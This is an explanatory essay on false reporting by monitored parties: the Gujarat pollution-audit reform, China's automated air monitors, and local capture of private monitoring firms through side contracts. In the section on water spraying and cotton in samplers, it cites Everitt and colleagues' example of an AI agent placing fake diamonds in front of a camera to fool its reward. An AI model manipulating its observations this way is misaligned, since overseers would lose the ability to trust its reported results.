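The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time were also 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. How much these firms reduced their understatement is less certain, because few of their readings had a matching back-check.

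About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants under the old system may have been especially likely not to file. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences in the plants' characteristics and found much the same effect on false reports of compliance. Under both systems, plants also knew the dates of audit visits in advance, so some may have cut their pollution for the day, as polluters did around American monitors. If they did this more when they expected an honest auditor, the reported readings would understate the change in auditors' behaviour.

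### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the reformed plants. Most of the difference was in wastewater, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants that had kept the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

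The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from plants far above it. This fits how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity. The share was more than 70% for plants above ten times the limit. Very dirty plants, which could lose their power supply, therefore had much more to lose from an honest audit than slightly dirty ones.

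Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 a plant, including costs to the plants, the auditors and the regulator, and its benefits at $7,300. They call both numbers tentative, partly because their estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution covers equipment but not the expense of running it.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some would probably have failed alone. For example, auditors paid a flat fee from a central fund would still compete to be lenient if plants could choose among them. Random assignment wouldn't have been enough either if the fee had stayed at its old level, because auditors still couldn't have afforded to take the samples.

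The bonus for accuracy started only in the second year, so the timing offers some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at reformed plants fell from season to season during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. But this comparison isn't randomised. At the start of the second year, the researchers also reassigned auditors and showed them how the bonus formula would have scored their first-year readings. Either change could account for part of the jump.

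The size of the bonus suggests that auditors had other motives. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so accurate readings could earn an auditor at most 17,500 rupees more than poor ones. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than auditors had been spending under the old system. On these averages, an auditor who cared only about that year's fee would have skipped the samples. Those who took them may have feared losing their certification or their place in a scheme that paid well above the market price.

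The back-checks themselves also seem to have made auditors more accurate. When the researchers began checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently been through a check became more accurate at those plants, but not at the reformed plants, where they had been expecting checks for nearly two years. This evidence is tentative, but it fits with auditors having just learned that a check was possible.

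The bonus formula rewarded lack of bias more than precision. For each pollutant, it calculated

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-checks

and then averaged the results. A reading that was too high could cancel one that was too low, so over many checks an erratic auditor with no bias would score about as well as a careful one. Squaring each difference before averaging would have rewarded precision too. But pollution changes over the ten days between two visits, so even a perfect auditor would then have lost points.

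### Monitors that report automatically

China's central government reduced false reporting of air quality by changing how it received the data. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and submit them without outside validation, although their cities had pollution targets to meet. From about 2012, the government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent it readings in real time and raised an alert when readings from nearby stations conflicted.

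*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares readings of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, from shortly before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The government installed new equipment for other pollutants but kept the existing PM10 instruments, so a new device couldn't have caused a sudden change in those readings.

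After automation, reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed higher. It averaged 99.5 micrograms after the change, so the earlier reports had been roughly a third too low. Satellite measurements showed no simultaneous jump, so a sudden worsening of the air is unlikely to explain the rise.

Underreporting was widespread but uneven. An American Economic Association summary of the version published in 2022 says that reported pollution rose in more than 70% of the cities for which the researchers made separate estimates. The rise was statistically significant in 33 cities. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

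Cities could automate before their deadline, and half of those in the first group did. Officials with something to hide might have picked a time of year when pollution was falling, so that the jump would be less visible, which would make the estimates too low. To check, the researchers also analysed the cities that had waited for the deadline, assuming these hadn't chosen their dates strategically.

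The jump doesn't show how officials had kept the figures low. They could have lowered individual readings or left out the worst hours, much as some American agencies may have left out whole days. The new system made both harder by sending data directly and by raising the minimum for a valid daily average from 12 hours of readings to 20, and for a valid annual average from 60 days to 324. Some of the increase may come from hours and days that had been missing from the record.

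After automation, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters. If the old figures had led them to underestimate the danger, they had probably bought too little protection. But the government was publicising air pollution at the same time, so the new readings may not have been the only reason searches increased.

The United States also replaced nursing homes' own reports of their staffing with payroll records. Homes keep these records to pay their staff, so a home that reports a nurse who doesn't exist must also account for her wages. Payroll also covers every day, which removes the advantage of bringing in extra staff for a short reporting period. The records show who was paid, but not how much care residents received.

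### Water cannons and cotton

Automation protected the figures during transmission to Beijing, but city leaders' careers still depended partly on clean air, and some officials began to interfere with the air that reached the sensor. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, cite government reports of water spraying near monitors, which lowers the particle count. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. Everitt and colleagues described the same problem in their grid, where an agent with a secure reward function can still put fake diamonds in front of the camera.

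At the start of 2016, the central government transferred nearly 1,500 air monitoring stations from city governments to six private firms. It divided the country into twelve groups of cities, and each firm won two. It spread each firm's territory over several provinces to make close ties with local officials less likely. Because the central government chose and paid the firms, the cities formally had no power over them.

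However, the six firms were also major suppliers of monitoring equipment, which cities buy for their own stations in industrial zones and outlying areas. Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts from 2015 to 2018 between local environmental bureaus and the six firms. They tested whether a city began to buy more from the firm that ran its national stations than from the other five.

Before the reform, a city and firm that did business at some point in the study period had a 12.5% chance of signing a contract in any given quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the city's own monitor than for other firms. These numbers are large partly because they exclude pairs that never signed a contract. With all possible pairs included, the increase was 1.2 points on a base of 0.9%, so contracts with the monitor more than doubled.

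The increase came from cities whose party secretary was young enough to be promoted. Officials over 57 are seldom promoted, and the researchers found no increase in cities led by someone older than that.

### Lower readings under the same sky

After a city signed its first contract with its own monitor, reported PM2.5 fell by about 5.4% compared with cities that had no such contract at the time, and reported PM10 fell by about 4%. Satellite estimates of PM2.5 near the same stations didn't change, but their margin of error is about 3%, so there may have been a small real improvement.

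Satellites could also miss a real clean-up confined to the streets around a monitor. Each reading in the main satellite data covers an area roughly 50 kilometres across, and the researchers interpolated these readings to a finer grid. But they found the same pattern in other satellite data with a resolution of one kilometre.

Enforcement records are also evidence against a local clean-up. After a contract, factories within 15 kilometres of a monitor became less likely to be penalised for air pollution, relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. The difference was at least 2.2 percentage points a quarter, compared with an average of 2.9%. More than half of it came from extra penalties for the distant factories, which tend to be smaller and cleaner. Penalties for other kinds of pollution didn't shift similarly. Officials who could expect favourable readings seem to have been more lenient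 with the large plants near monitors.

In quarters with much more rain than usual, reported PM2.5 fell by about 3.5% after a contract instead of 5.4%. This hints that the method was spraying, which would achieve less in wet weather because rain also clears particles from the air. Nobody observed the tampering, and officials may have done it while the firms simply ignored it.

Cities weren't randomly chosen to sign these contracts, and those that did were larger and more polluted. Readings didn't fall before the contracts, as they should have if cities were rewarding firms for readings they had already lowered. Nor did they rise, as they should have if firms were keeping readings high until they won some business. Cities may also have bought from their monitor because they had got to know it, which could explain the contracts but not why reported pollution then fell while the satellite estimates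 stayed the same.

The claim that such deals undid much of the reform's benefit is less secure. Among cities that began with dirty air, satellite estimates of PM2.5 fell by about 0.56 micrograms less in those that had signed a contract with their monitor. Fisman and colleagues compare this with an estimated benefit of 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms and conclude that the deals cancelled 65% to 130% of the improvement. But that benefit estimate comes from a study of the earlier move to real-time monitoring, so it doesn't measure the effect of handing the stations to outside firms.

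### How independent an outside monitor is

Fisman and colleagues compare cities that had signed a contract with their monitoring firm to cities that hadn't. All of these cities had outside monitors, so the findings don't show that China should have left the stations under city control. A firm with a side contract may still report more honest readings than an official who can tamper with the equipment by stuffing it with gauze.

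China's contracts show that choosing and paying the measurer centrally isn't enough. In the earlier formula for a bonus and an audit, an agent pads its report by b/k, where b is what it earns for each flattering point and k is the strength of the audit. The contracts set the official b to zero, but a city could raise it again by offering the measuring firm other work. Once b is above zero, the padding also depends on k, which combines the chance of being caught with the penalty.

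The Gujarat reform stopped plants from choosing and paying their auditors. An auditor who sold a favourable reading also faced a one-in-five chance that somebody would repeat the measurement within weeks. The old system required plants to change auditors every few years to limit close ties between them, but its figures were still mostly false. An auditor who expects to lose a client after three years can use a reputation for leniency to attract the next one.

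Fisman and colleagues suggest that China's government ban its monitoring firms from selling anything else to the cities they measure. They note that this might discourage firms from bidding, since the companies best able to run the stations also sell the equipment. Unannounced checks with a second instrument would raise k without restricting those sales. Satellites can't easily replace such checks, because they reveal a 5% gap only on average across many cities and are too imprecise to prove misreporting in any one city.

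The people who check the auditors are outside measurers too, and could also sell favorable reports. Duflo and colleagues warn that the improvement in Gujarat could fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors, and two years may have been too short for such collusion to develop.
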